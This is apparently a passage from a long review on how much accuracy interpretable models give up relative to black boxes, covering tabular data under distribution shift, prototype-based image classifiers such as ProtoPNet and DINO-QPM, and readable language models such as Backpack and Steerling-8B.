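Interpretable models can also grow with the data, since more rows let an analyst add pair terms or leaves with less risk of overfitting. Suppose that in the worked example, pair terms reduce the simple class's approximation error from 0.01 to 0.004 but raise its estimation error from 20/n to 60/n. The enlarged class then has lower error than the original class above about 6,700 rows, and lower error than the flexible class below 35,000. At 100,000 rows, its error exceeds the flexible class's by 0.0026,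 compared with 0.0082 for the original class.

*Revisiting Chebyshev Polynomial and Anisotropic RBF Models for Tabular Regression* (2026) compares explainable boosting machines with other methods on 55 tabular datasets, the largest with 581,835 rows. The researchers switched off the pairwise interaction terms in the explainable boosting machines to reduce computing time, and they warn that this may understate those models' performance.

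The larger model takes more work to read because each pair term adds another plot. Trees can grow even faster. Under the earlier bound for models that make one prediction per piece, halving the approximation error with three features can take eight times as many leaves, so a seven-leaf tree could need 56.

A size limit such as Rudin's index card prevents this growth. More rows can then reduce the readable model's estimation error but not its approximation error, so on a very large table, almost all of the remaining accuracy gap would come from the limit.

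## Whether interpretable models hold up better when the data change

Additional training data improve a model only if they resemble the data the model will be used on. A hospital that buys a model trained elsewhere, or keeps its own for ten years, can't assume they will. Researchers call a difference between the two kinds of data a distribution shift.

### How a hospital's data can change

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) distinguishes shifts in the features, in the outcome rate and in the relation between features and outcome. Suppose a hospital uses a single rule, which predicts that all patients aged 70 or over will be readmitted within a year and that no younger patients will.

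| | Aged 70 or over | Readmitted, under 70 | Readmitted, 70 or over | Readmitted overall | Accuracy of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 50% | 20% | 60% | 40% | 70% |
| More older patients | 80% | 20% | 60% | 52% | 64% |
| Home visits for older patients | 50% | 20% | 30% | 25% | 55% |

When more older patients arrive, the features shift but the relation between age and readmission stays the same. The rule becomes less accurate because older patients are harder to predict, but no other rule based on age would do better. When nurses start visiting older patients at home, the relation itself shifts. The rule is now wrong about most older patients, and predicting that nobody will be readmitted would be 75% accurate. The outcome rate changes in both cases. Gardner and colleagues write that real shifts are almost always an unknown mixture of all three kinds.

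Interpretable models could cope better with such changes in two ways. They might lose less accuracy, because a model with few features has fewer that can go wrong, although they might also lose more, because a model with three features depends heavily on each. Their faults might also be easier for people to notice and repair. For example, a doctor who sees that a pneumonia model treats asthma as protective can ask whether patients with asthma survived only because they had more intensive care.

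### Accuracy before and after a shift

TableShift is a benchmark of 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks. For each task, Gardner and colleagues trained models on one population and tested them on new cases from that population and on cases from a different one. The accuracy of tuned boosted trees fell by 1.25 points when they predicted income in a different region, by 5.9 points when they predicted readmission for diabetic patients admitted from a different source, and by 22.6 points when the FICO data were split by the outside risk estimate. The largest drop was 34.5 points, for predicting whether pupils at other schools would answer a question correctly. These drops are probably larger than usual, because Gardner and colleagues kept only tasks where strong models lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy.

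In TableShift, accuracy before and after the shift had a correlation of 0.81 across all tasks and 19 methods. If this also holds for interpretable models, a scorecard that is nearly as accurate as a black box at one hospital should also be nearly as accurate as the black box at another. But TableShift included no interpretable models. The correlation also pools all the tasks, so part of it may only reflect that some tasks are easier than others both before and after the shift.

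Methods designed to withstand shifts tended to lose less accuracy, but mainly because they were less accurate to begin with. The same could happen with simple models. If a small tree's accuracy falls from 76% to 72% and a boosted ensemble's from 80% to 74%, the tree has lost less, but the ensemble still makes fewer mistakes.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, looked at each shift separately. Their benchmark, WhyShift, covers five data sets on income, housing moves, health insurance, taxi rides and road accidents. They compared 22 methods, with 200 settings for each, on seven shifts to a new place, a later year or a different age group. In the two shifts where changes in the features caused most of the loss in accuracy, accuracy before the shift explained 75% and 84% of the variation in accuracy after it. In the other five, where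 the relation between the features and the outcome changed more, accuracy before the shift explained between 4% and 51%.

Changes in the relation seem to be common, which makes it harder to choose a model in advance. They caused most of the fall in at least 80% of the pairs of populations where accuracy fell by more than eight points. In *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (2023, last revised in 2025), an expanded version of the study with eight data sets and 45 methods, Wang, Liu and colleagues again found that these changes were the most common kind.

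Liu and colleagues suspect that unrecorded variables are the reason. Within one population, such variables only add noise, but when they differ between populations, they change the relation that every model has learned, whether or not the model is interpretable.

WhyShift included one readable method, logistic regression. Random forests and boosted trees predicted well on the new population in six of the seven cases, but their accuracy dropped no less than that of other methods. Liu and colleagues think the ensembles may have done well after the shift simply because they fitted the original population better. This explanation gives no reason to expect a readable model to do better than the ensembles after a shift.

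Tabular foundation models can also do worse when the data change. *TabArena* splits its tables at random, so their lead there doesn't show how well they perform after a shift. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested them on the FICO data and on data about voting and children's exposure to lead. Models pretrained on real tables lost the most, about 1.9 AUC points on average, while some others improved slightly. These losses can't be compared with the 22.6 points of accuracy that boosted trees lost on FICO, because a change in the outcome rate can greatly reduce accuracy while barely changing the ranking of borrowers, and therefore the AUC.

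Columns can also change or become unavailable, for instance when a hospital stops ordering a blood test. On classification tasks in *TabFSBench* (2025), language models adapted to tables were among the methods whose performance fell least after such changes. However, they were not the best when all the columns were intact or only a few had changed.

So far there is little evidence that interpretable models lose less accuracy when the data change. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026), a paper on additive models with pair terms, says it is largely unknown whether these models generalise differently from black boxes.

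### Deliberate changes to the data

An applicant who knows how a lender's model works might change a few entries to get a loan. Such an attack is a feature shift designed to cause mistakes. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, prove that short rule lists are easy to attack. If each rule checks a single fact, changing one entry per person raises the error rate by at least the share of all people who have the outcome and match none of the "no" rules that open the list.

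In the hospital example, 30 of every 100 patients are 70 or over and will be readmitted. The theorem therefore guarantees that one false entry per patient raises the rule's error rate from 30% to at least 60%. An attacker could even make the rule wrong about every patient by changing the recorded age group of those it classifies correctly.

The proof doesn't compare rule lists with black boxes, which may be just as fragile. *Boundary on the Table* (2025) reports attacks that succeeded about as often against interpretable models (97.4% for logistic regression and 95.7% for a decision tree) as against black boxes (95.8% for XGBoost and 96.8% for TabPFN). An older attack that the paper lists for comparison succeeded only 32% of the time against a decision tree and 61% against a deep network, so the result depends on the type of attack. Outside tabular data, *Are Inherently Interpretable Models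 More Robust?* (2025) found that an interpretable model for recognising emotion in music lost less performance under attack than two black boxes.

### Models that tie until conditions change

Models with equally good test scores can also perform differently elsewhere, a problem researchers call underspecification. Suppose that every patient aged 70 or over stays on the geriatric ward and nobody else does. A rule that uses the ward then makes the same predictions as the rule that uses age, and both are 70% accurate. A second hospital has similar patients but no geriatric ward. There the age rule is still 70% accurate, but the ward rule predicts that nobody will be readmitted and is 60% accurate.

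Both rules are extremely simple, so simplicity doesn't prevent this kind of failure. Readability still helps, because a doctor who knows the second hospital could reject the ward rule before anyone uses it.

Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, demonstrated the problem with neural networks that drive a simulated taxi. They trained 100 networks, which differed only in their random starting weights, to imitate an optimal driver who completes five jobs without running out of fuel. They checked every possible course of events and confirmed that 82 networks behaved identically and always completed all five jobs. They then picked five of these in which the features ranked differently in importance and gave them more jobs to complete. The table gives each network's probability of finishing.

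| Network | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.176 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.94 | 0 |
| Majority vote of the five | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With seven jobs, networks whose behaviour had been indistinguishable ranged from always failing to always succeeding. The feature rankings showed that the networks differed internally, but Gross and colleagues leave the question of how these differences relate to particular shifts to future work. The experiment used one simulation and no interpretable models, so it is evidence of underspecification but not of any advantage for interpretable models.

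Gross and colleagues also considered a driver that may take any action at least one of the five networks would take. Some sequence of these actions always completes all ten jobs, but someone has to find that sequence under the new conditions.

### Keeping the whole Rashomon set

A hospital that keeps many good models could switch when one of them fails. Hsu and colleagues prove that a Rashomon set is stable under a small enough feature shift. They measure the shift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Let D be the distribution before the shift and D′ the one after it, and let the loss lie between 0 and 1. If

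KL(D‖D′) ≤ ε²/8

then every model within ε/2 of the best one before the shift is within ε of the best one after it.

If ε = 0.02, the divergence can be at most 0.00005, which guarantees that no model's loss changes by more than 0.005. If one model's loss starts 0.01 higher than another's, the higher loss might rise by 0.005 while the lower one falls by 0.005, so the gap grows to at most 0.02.

This covers only a tiny shift. If only the share of patients aged 70 or over changes, it can rise from 50% to about 50.5%. The rise to 80% in the hospital example has a divergence of about 0.22, for which the theorem needs an ε of more than 1. Since no loss exceeds 1, every possible model is within that tolerance, and the guarantee is uninformative. The theorem also excludes changes in the relation between features and outcome, which WhyShift found to be the most common kind. It applies equally to sets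 of black-box models. It also compares models only with the best one in their class, so all of them could become much less accurate together.

A related theorem allows any kind of change, provided it affects few rows. If K of n training rows change, every model in the set stays within the old tolerance plus 2K/n. For example, changing 20 rows in 1,000 raises a tolerance of two percentage points to six.

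Switching models can help after larger changes, but only if the replacement makes different predictions. Hsu and colleagues show that the error rates of two models on attacked data differ by at most the share of cases on which they disagree. If an attack raises one model's error rate to 60%, a replacement that disagrees with it on 10% of the attacked cases still has an error rate of at least 50%. In experiments with trees from TreeFARMS, attacks designed for the best tree did less harm to trees whose predictions differed more from it. The hospital still has to notice that something is wrong, which can take a long time when the outcome is readmission within a year.

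Publishing many models also reduces privacy. A single small tree reveals little about the people in its training data, but an attacker can learn more about them from each additional tree. Hsu and colleagues trained sets of trees on 100 rows of data, then used a program to try to reconstruct those rows from as many as 200 of the trees. The reconstructions were more accurate when the trees disagreed more, so the diversity that makes switching useful also exposes more data. Multilayer neural networks showed a similar trade-off. Hsu and colleagues suggest that organisations keep a diverse set internally and disclose only a few of its models.

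### Whether people can repair the damage

Liu and colleagues give the most detailed example of a repair. They trained XGBoost on Californian census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, then applied it in Puerto Rico, where its accuracy was 10.3 points lower. To find out why, they trained one model on each population and fitted a small decision tree to show where the two models disagreed most. The tree identified college-educated people in jobs such as management, finance and teaching.

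Liu and colleagues guessed that language mattered in these jobs, since Spanish predominates in Puerto Rico. They added each person's English proficiency from the census as a feature. This reduced the drop from 10.3 points to 2.1 and improved the accuracy of all 22 methods in Puerto Rico. The feature made no significant difference when they moved the models to South Dakota.

This is good evidence that a person who understands a shift can repair much of the damage. But the repaired models were black boxes, and the readable tree served only to locate the problem. The repair also required outcomes from the new population, which a hospital adopting a model for the first time doesn't have. An interpretable model might have an advantage there, because a doctor can look for a suspicious rule before it harms any patient.

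In the New York electrical project, engineers found faults by reading simple models, but the faults were in the data and the project had no comparison group. None of the shift studies above compares how well people repair readable models and black boxes. A direct test would give teams of doctors and analysts a model that had failed at a new hospital, readable for half the teams and a black box for the rest, and measure how much accuracy each team recovered in a fixed time. It would also have to count repairs that made the predictions worse, because in the apartment experiments, people who could see the model's weights were often worse at correcting an obvious mistake.

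## Interpretable image classifiers and their accuracy cost

A doctor can question a rule about age because she knows what age means. An image classifier starts from pixels, which have no fixed meaning. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. The 20,000th number might describe a beak in one photograph and the sky in the next, and moving the camera slightly changes nearly all the numbers. A person couldn't interpret a rule that tests a few of these numbers, and the rule would probably predict badly too.

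Rudin considers most image problems non-noisy and accepts that complex networks do best on them. Researchers who want an interpretable image classifier therefore usually use a neural network to compute features from the pixels and make only the later steps readable. On photographs of birds and cars, the best of these models are now about as accurate as the same network with an ordinary final layer.

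### How ProtoPNet recognises a woodpecker

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, a paper that Rudin co-wrote, introduced ProtoPNet, the prototypical part network. It identifies a bird by comparing parts of a new photograph with parts of its training photographs:

1. A neural network turns the photograph into a grid of 7 × 7 patches and describes each patch with a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers.
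2. The model has ten prototypes for each of 200 species. Each prototype is a list of the same length, and the model measures its distance d from each of the 49 patches.
3. It converts each distance into a similarity score and keeps the highest of the 49 scores for each prototype.
4. A linear layer multiplies the 2,000 remaining scores by weights and adds them up for each species. The species with the highest total is the prediction.

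The similarity score is

log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε))

where ε is a tiny constant. If ε is 0.0001, a squared distance of 1 gives a score of about 0.7 and a squared distance of 0.01 gives 4.6.

Chen and colleagues show how the model classifies a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker. One of that species' prototypes shows a head and scored 6.499 against the head in the photograph. Another shows a wing and scored 4.392 against the wing. With weights of 1, these two matches would add about 10.9 points to the species' total. The model scores the species' other eight prototypes and those of the other 199 species in the same way, and the red-bellied woodpecker had the highest total. For each match, a birdwatcher can compare the training photograph with the new one.

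Training has three stages. The first adjusts the network and the prototypes together, so that each photograph has a patch close to one of its own species' prototypes and no patch close to another species' prototypes. The prototypes are still only lists of numbers that can't be shown as pictures, so the second stage replaces each one with the nearest patch from a training photograph of the same species. The third adjusts the weights in the linear layer and pushes the negative ones towards zero, so that the model relies less on evidence such as "this is not a crow".

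Replacing the prototypes could change some predictions. Chen and colleagues prove that a correct prediction stays correct if the prototypes move only a short distance and the winning species leads by enough. With ten prototypes per species, the lead must be at least 13.9 points, more than the woodpecker's head and wing contribute together. The theorem may therefore cover few photographs, and the measured accuracy is a better guide.

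### Trees, shorter explanations and named concepts

ProtoTree arranges the prototypes in a decision tree. At each node, the model checks whether the prototype's similarity to some part of the image is above a threshold, then goes left or right until it reaches a species. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021), a user study of image explanations, reports that the tree for birds has 511 decision nodes and takes up to ten steps. In its pilot tests, this was too much for people to take in.

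PIP-Net is designed to give shorter explanations. Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2025) report in *Tell me why* that it has 495 prototypes for the same 200 species and uses about four in a typical prediction. But its prototypes don't have to correspond to any real training patch.

To identify a bird's species, a concept bottleneck model uses concepts that people have named, such as "hooked beak" or "grey wings". A network predicts from the image whether each concept is present, and a second model predicts the species from those predictions alone. The second model can be a points score or a small tree, because the concepts work like the columns of a table. The basic version requires people to label the concepts in the training images. *DINO-QPM* (Zimmermann, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn, 2026) states that attempts to add concepts to an already trained network have difficulty reaching competitive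 accuracy.

### ProtoPNet against two baselines

Most of these papers use the same two benchmarks. One has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species and the other has 16,185 photographs of 196 car models, according to *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (2025).

Chen and colleagues first compared ProtoPNet with the same network without prototypes. The table shows the percentage of birds each version identified correctly in photographs already cropped to the bird.

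| Network | ProtoPNet | Same network without prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1 | 74.6 |
| VGG-19 | 78.0 | 75.1 |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2 | 82.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0 | 81.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2 | 80.5 |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1 | 82.2 |

Using prototypes lowered accuracy by up to 3.5 percentage points with some networks and raised it by up to 2.9 with others, for an average loss of 0.8. On images of cars, accuracy differed by at most 3 points.

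The best classifiers of the time had a larger lead over ProtoPNet, at least on uncropped photographs. One of them, MA-CNN, identified 86.5% of birds correctly, while single ProtoPNets identified 72.7% to 75.7%. Adding the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 80.8%. With cropped photographs, three ProtoPNets together reached 84.8%, compared with 85.4% for the best rival, which also learned from labels marking the parts of each bird. On cars, the combined model reached 91.4% and MA-CNN 92.8%.

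Chen and colleagues argue that the combined model keeps its readable form because it is still a sum of similarities. However, a reader has 30 prototypes per species to examine instead of ten.

### Results with modern pretrained networks

Researchers now often start from a vision foundation model, a network pretrained on a huge collection of photographs. They keep its weights fixed and train only a small addition. DINOv2, trained on unlabelled photographs, is a common choice.

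Turbé and colleagues built ProtoFM this way. It uses only 74 prototypes for all 200 bird species, and about six in a typical prediction. *ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) first groups the network's patch descriptions into a fixed set of typical patches, then uses those as prototypes.

DINO-QPM, by Zimmermann and colleagues, has the simplest last stage. A small network turns DINOv2's description of each patch into several hundred features and averages each feature over the image. An optimisation then picks 50 features and assigns five of them to each species. A species' score is the unweighted sum of its five features. Brewer's blackbird and the rusty blackbird share four of their five features, so only the fifth separates them. For Brewer's blackbird, this feature highlights the beak, which birdwatchers also use to tell the two species apart.

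The table gives accuracy in per cent. The columns headed "network" show the same pretrained network with an ordinary final layer.

| Readable model | Pretrained network | Birds | Birds, network | Cars | Cars, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoQuant | ResNet-50 | 82.5 | 84.5 | 88.2 | 89.0 |
| ProtoQuant | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 87.6 | 88.4 | 92.6 | 92.4 |
| ProtoQuant | DeiT-Small | 86.9 | 86.9 | 91.0 | 89.9 |
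| ProtoFM | DINOv2 | 86.3 | 89.6 | 92.4 | 88.2 |
| DINO-QPM | DINOv2 | 88.3 | 87.9 | 94.0 | 91.7 |

Turbé and colleagues took their DINOv2 baseline from the original DINOv2 paper. Zimmermann and colleagues trained their own, and explain that the original test also used the output of earlier layers, which helps accuracy. On birds, DINO-QPM is 0.4 points ahead of the baseline they trained but 1.3 points behind the published 89.6%.

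The comparison also favours the interpretable models in one respect, because ProtoFM and DINO-QPM both train extra layers between DINOv2 and the final stage, while the baseline has only a linear layer. Part of the interpretable models' lead on cars may come from these extra layers. A fairer comparison would add the same layers to the black box.

These baselines may not be the best classifiers available. In the three papers, the highest bird score is 89.6%, from DINOv2 with a linear layer, and the highest car score is 94.0%, from DINO-QPM. A black box designed solely for accuracy on these photographs might beat both.

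ImageNet is a harder test, with 1,000 classes of everyday objects. ProtoQuant identified 77.9% of images correctly with ResNet-50, compared with 80.9% for the network alone. With ConvNeXt-Large the figures were 82.9% and 84.1%. With a vision transformer called ViT-B/16 they were 80.1% and 80.7%, although that network scores 81.1% with its usual final layer. ProtoQuant loses about one to three points, which is clear progress over InfoDisent, an earlier prototype method that lost 13 points with ResNet-50. However, Janusz and colleagues didn't compare ProtoQuant with the most accurate ImageNet classifiers, which score higher than these three networks.

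The loss in accuracy also depends on how many prototypes a person is willing to read. On bird images with ConvNeXt-Tiny, ProtoQuant reached 87.8% accuracy with all its prototypes. Limiting each species to its ten most important prototypes reduced accuracy to 67.2%, and further training raised it to 86.1%. With the limit and further training, ProtoQuant was therefore 2.3 points less accurate than the network alone, compared with 0.6 points without the limit.

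### Medical images

Turbé and colleagues also tested ProtoFM on chest X-rays, using a network pretrained on such images. For detecting pneumonia, ProtoFM had an AUC of 0.861, while the same network with a linear layer had 0.884. This 2.3-point gap is larger than the gap between additive models and tuned boosted trees on typical tabular datasets.

Rudin's group has worked with radiologists on mammograms. In her interview with AIhub, she says they found a type of asymmetry between the two breasts that can predict cancer years in advance. This is a different way to make image analysis interpretable, because a radiologist can see the asymmetry and add it to a table beside age and family history. Rudin doesn't compare the accuracy of this approach with a black box's in the interview, so it isn't evidence about the accuracy gap between interpretable and black-box models.

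### Similar to the network, or similar to a person?

A prototype explains a prediction only if the network's measure of similarity resembles a person's judgment of it. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) showed two ways they can differ.

The first experiment added imperceptible noise to part of a photograph. ProtoPNet had matched a prototype of a bird's head to the head in the photograph, but with the noise it matched the same prototype to the bird's stomach, with an even higher score. It still named the right species, so a user who checked only the answer would not have noticed the problem.

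In the second experiment, which needed no deliberate attack, Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the photographs of 100 of the 200 species into low-quality JPEG files, as might happen if half of a hospital's scans came from another clinic. They trained ProtoPNet on the mixture and then tested it on uncompressed photographs of the affected species. The two versions looked almost the same to a person, but the similarity scores dropped sharply and accuracy fell. The network had learned to use traces of the compression, while its explanations highlighted ordinary parts of birds.

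Hoffmann and colleagues present this as a warning and don't dispute that prototypes are generally useful. They also found that training on altered photographs made ProtoPNet more robust but less accurate. If users need explanations they can rely on, the accuracy gap should include this loss.

*Birds look like cars* (2025) gave a bird classifier prototypes taken from photographs of cars, so it justified its answers by pointing to car parts. Its accuracy fell by about 12.5 points on average. If its reasoning depended on the pictures, accuracy should have fallen much further, since it had 200 species to choose from. The pictures seem to matter less than the network's numerical representations.

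Explanations can also be incomplete. Turbé and colleagues found that the three or four prototypes usually displayed often account for less than half of the score, and they propose printing the share that those prototypes explain. They also tested several models on artificial birds, for which they knew exactly which parts distinguish the species. PIP-Net's prototypes matched the same body parts very consistently, but the model scored zero on a test of whether its explanations picked out the distinguishing parts.

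Newer models fix some of these faults. ProtoQuant's explanations, for example, are more stable than ProtoPNet's. When researchers altered parts of a photograph that should not matter, ProtoQuant's accuracy fell only from 87.9% to 86.2%, while ProtoPNet's fell from 76.4% to 68.2%. But ProtoQuant's prototypes matched human labels for body parts about as consistently as ProtoPNet's (0.47 against 0.46, where 1 is perfect), so its explanations are not much easier to put into words.

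Concept models avoid some of this, because each concept has a name from the start. But the network's output for a concept can contain more information than the name suggests. If two species both have grey wings, the network could learn to output 0.91 for "grey wings" on one and 0.97 on the other. Both outputs count as yes, but the model that predicts species from these outputs can use the difference to tell the two apart. Researchers call this leakage. Rounding each output to 0 or 1 would stop it, but would also remove whatever accuracy the leakage provided. Kim and colleagues also cite work by Margeloiu and others, who found that the concepts these models learn do not correspond to the real ones.

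### What people gain from the explanations

For *HIVE*, Kim and colleagues ran 19 studies with 50 people each. In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether it was correct. With ProtoPNet, they accepted 73% of the correct predictions but also 54% of the wrong ones. With ProtoTree, they accepted 66% of the correct predictions and 63% of the wrong ones, so its explanations hardly helped them notice mistakes.

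In another task, participants saw explanations for four possible species, without the names, and picked the one they thought was right. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. On photographs that the models had classified correctly, people chose correctly 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree. With GradCAM, a post-hoc method that colours the regions an ordinary network relied on, they chose correctly 71.2% of the time. This is some evidence against the view that built-in explanations serve people better than added ones. But GradCAM's advantage may not be reliable, since people did little better than chance with it when the network was wrong.

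Participants' similarity ratings barely correlated (0.06) with ProtoTree's. Most participants understood how a decision tree works, so the problem was probably the prototypes.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes Kim and colleagues' study for hiding the similarity scores and grouping the prototypes by species, which is not how many of these models reach a decision. It also argues that people's fine-grained ratings of vague qualities are unreliable. The objection about hidden scores is fair, because ProtoPNet's prediction is a sum of them. But people who need the scores to follow the match are relying on the network's measure of similarity, which they were supposed to check.

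The participants were not bird experts either, which Kim and colleagues list among the study's limits. An ornithologist might get more from the same pictures. Participants still wanted explanations, and said they would prefer a model without them only if it were at least 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones.

### How much of the model is readable

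ProtoPNet and its successors are accurate networks in which only the last stage is readable. A person can add up the woodpecker's similarity scores but cannot work out from the pixels why the head scored 6.499 rather than 2.

The underlying network also accounts for most of the accuracy. When Zimmermann and colleagues replaced DINOv2 with its predecessor, DINO, and kept the same kind of readable stage on top, accuracy on birds fell from 88.3% to 37.1%. Adding layers to the small network in the middle raised accuracy considerably, so some of the computation had moved from the readable stage into layers nobody can read. DINO-QPM keeps the black box and replaces its last layer, whereas on the FICO data a seven-leaf tree replaced the boosted trees entirely. A small accuracy gap here is therefore no evidence that a simple model could classify the images on its own.

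Defenders could reply that tables depend on opaque measurements too. Doctors call a points score readable even when it uses a blood test whose chemistry few of them could explain. But a laboratory can check a glucose reading against another method, because glucose has a definition outside the model, whereas a prototype has none until somebody tests what it responds to. Zimmermann and colleagues partly tested this by measuring where DINO-QPM's features were active, and found 95% of the activity on or just beside the bird. This rules out many features that respond to the background, but it doesn't establish that a feature active on the beak is measuring the beak's shape.

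A readable last stage still makes some faults easier to find and repair. Users can spot flaws by looking at the prototypes, but fixing them normally takes slow retraining that may not work. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* offers a faster method, which produces many equally good ProtoPNets at once so that a user can choose one without the flaw. For example, if a pneumonia model had a prototype showing a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray, a radiologist could switch to a model that doesn't use the label. In the JPEG experiment, though, the prototypes showed ordinary parts of birds, so none looked suspicious enough to reject.

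## Interpretable models of language

Text suits interpretable models better than images do, because words already have meanings. Anyone can check a rule that counts the word "dull" against a film. How much accuracy a model loses by using such rules depends on the task. A model that classifies a review as positive or negative chooses once between two labels, while a model that writes a review must repeatedly choose the next token (a word or part of a word) from tens of thousands of candidates. Researchers have built text classifiers that a person can follow from start to finish, but for generating text they have so far made only parts of large networks interpretable.

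### Adding up phrases

A simple readable classifier gives every short phrase a weight and adds up the weights of the phrases in a text. Phrases capture expressions such as "not good" that single words miss, but a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10¹² three-word phrases. In one set of financial news sentences, 91% of the three-word phrases in the training data appeared only once, which is too little evidence to set a weight.

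Singh, Askari and colleagues (2022), in *Augmenting Interpretable Models with LLMs during Training*, use a language model to set the weights and then discard it:

1. They fine-tune BERT, a language model with about 110 million parameters, on the labelled texts.
2. BERT turns each phrase, on its own, into a list of numbers. Phrases with similar meanings tend to get similar lists.
3. They add up the lists for all the phrases in a text and fit a linear model to the totals.
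4. Multiplying a phrase's list by the linear model's weights gives a single number, the phrase's own weight, which goes into a dictionary.

A rare phrase such as "dreadfully slow" can get a sensible weight because it resembles common phrases. A computer classifies a new text by looking up the text's phrases in the dictionary and adding their weights.

The table gives test accuracy in per cent. GPT-3 received instructions but no training on these data sets.

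| Data set | Phrase counts | Phrase weights from BERT | Fine-tuned BERT | Prompted GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial news | 85.0 | 92.8 | 98.0 | 39.6 |
| Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 75.0 | 81.6 | 87.5 | 82.7 |
| Film reviews (SST2) | 82.8 | 86.9 | 92.4 | 90.5 |
| Emotions in tweets | 89.0 | 89.5 | 93.6 | 45.1 |

The new weights roughly halved the average gap to fine-tuned BERT, from 9.9 points to 5.2, but the gap is still large. On financial news, the dictionary makes more than three times as many errors as BERT. The GPT-3 column is mainly of historical interest, since later language models follow instructions much better.

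Part of the remaining gap probably comes from scoring each phrase separately and adding up the scores. In "hardly the best film of the year", a model that uses two-word phrases scores "the best" and "best film" but cannot connect them to "hardly". Many texts are easier. When Singh and colleagues used the dictionary for the half of the texts on which it was most confident and BERT for the rest, accuracy was only about half a point lower than with BERT alone.

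A person can follow any one prediction, but the dictionary is too long to read in full because the Rotten Tomatoes data contain 147,426 different three-word phrases. Singh and colleagues also built decision trees that check for groups of phrases. CART picks a phrase, GPT-3 writes 100 similar ones, and the algorithm drops any that make the split worse. These trees are shorter than the dictionary but predicted less well.

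### Concepts as columns

Concept bottlenecks, which some image classifiers use, also work for text. A language model scores each text on a list of named concepts, and a linear model predicts the label from the scores. Text Bottleneck Models use GPT-4 for the scoring. According to *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024), this takes several queries per text, which limited the tests to 250 texts. The paper's own method gets the scores from a smaller model that compares each text with descriptions of the concepts, and can handle data sets of more than 500,000 texts.

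*Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025), a study of hate speech and replies to it, uses single adjectives as concepts because people can easily verify them. A moderator who sees that a comment scored high on "hostile" can read the comment and judge whether it is hostile. People have no comparably good way to check a prototype in an image classifier.

As with images, a simple scorecard can use the concept scores as input columns, but a black box produces those scores, so the scorecard's accuracy depends heavily on a model that nobody can interpret. *Concept Layers* (2025) objects that these methods rely on an outside language model for their concepts and have to be built separately for each task.

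### Backpack models

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Researchers often report perplexity, which is e raised to the loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model's uncertainty is about the same as in a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Most language models are transformers, networks that combine information from all the earlier tokens through many layers.

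Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, made the last step of this computation readable. Their model learns 16 "sense vectors" for each token, and these stay the same in every sentence. To predict what follows position i, it adds up the senses of all the tokens so far:

oᵢ = Σⱼ Σₗ αₗᵢⱼ C(xⱼ)ₗ

Here C(xⱼ)ₗ is sense l of the token at position j, and α is that sense's weight. The total oᵢ determines the score of every possible next token.

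Anyone can list the tokens that a sense makes more likely. One sense of "science" raises the probability of "fiction", another that of "replication" and another that of "settled". Editing a sense also has a similar effect in every context. Words such as "CEO" and "nurse" tended to have one sense that carried a gender stereotype, and shrinking that sense greatly reduced the bias in a limited test.

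The largest Backpack had 170 million parameters and a perplexity of 20.1. A transformer with 124 million parameters had about the same perplexity (20.2), so the Backpack needed 37% more parameters to match it. At equal size the Backpack is probably slightly worse. A Backpack with 100 million parameters had a perplexity of 23.5. A transformer of that size would probably have about 22, since one with 70 million parameters had 24.5 and the one with 124 million had 20.2.

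However, an ordinary transformer computes the weights α, so a reader can see that the model used the "fiction" sense of "science" in this sentence but not why. The dictionary of senses is also large, with about 804,000 entries for a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Using fewer senses hurts prediction. In a shorter training run, perplexity was 26.0 with 16 senses per token and 38.6 with one.

### A language model with named concepts

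Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs, has eight billion parameters, far more than the Backpacks. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes its training on about 1.35 trillion tokens. Just before the final layer, the model splits its internal state into three parts. The first is a weighted sum of more than 33,000 known concepts, such as "academic and commercial publishing". The second is a weighted sum of about 100,000 unknown concepts, which the model learned without labels. The third is a residual that holds whatever the concepts leave out. Each possible token's score is exactly the sum of the contributions from the three parts.

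Suppose the known concepts add 3 to a token's score, the unknown concepts add 4 and the residual adds 1. The concepts then account for 7/8 of the score, or 87.5%. Steerling's measured average for this share is 87.6%. That figure includes the unknown concepts, which have no names, so we can't tell from it how much of a typical prediction a person could put into words.

In this design, removing the residual would make every prediction pass through concepts and raise the figure to 100%. Madsen and colleagues tried this and found that it reduced capability too much, so they kept the residual.

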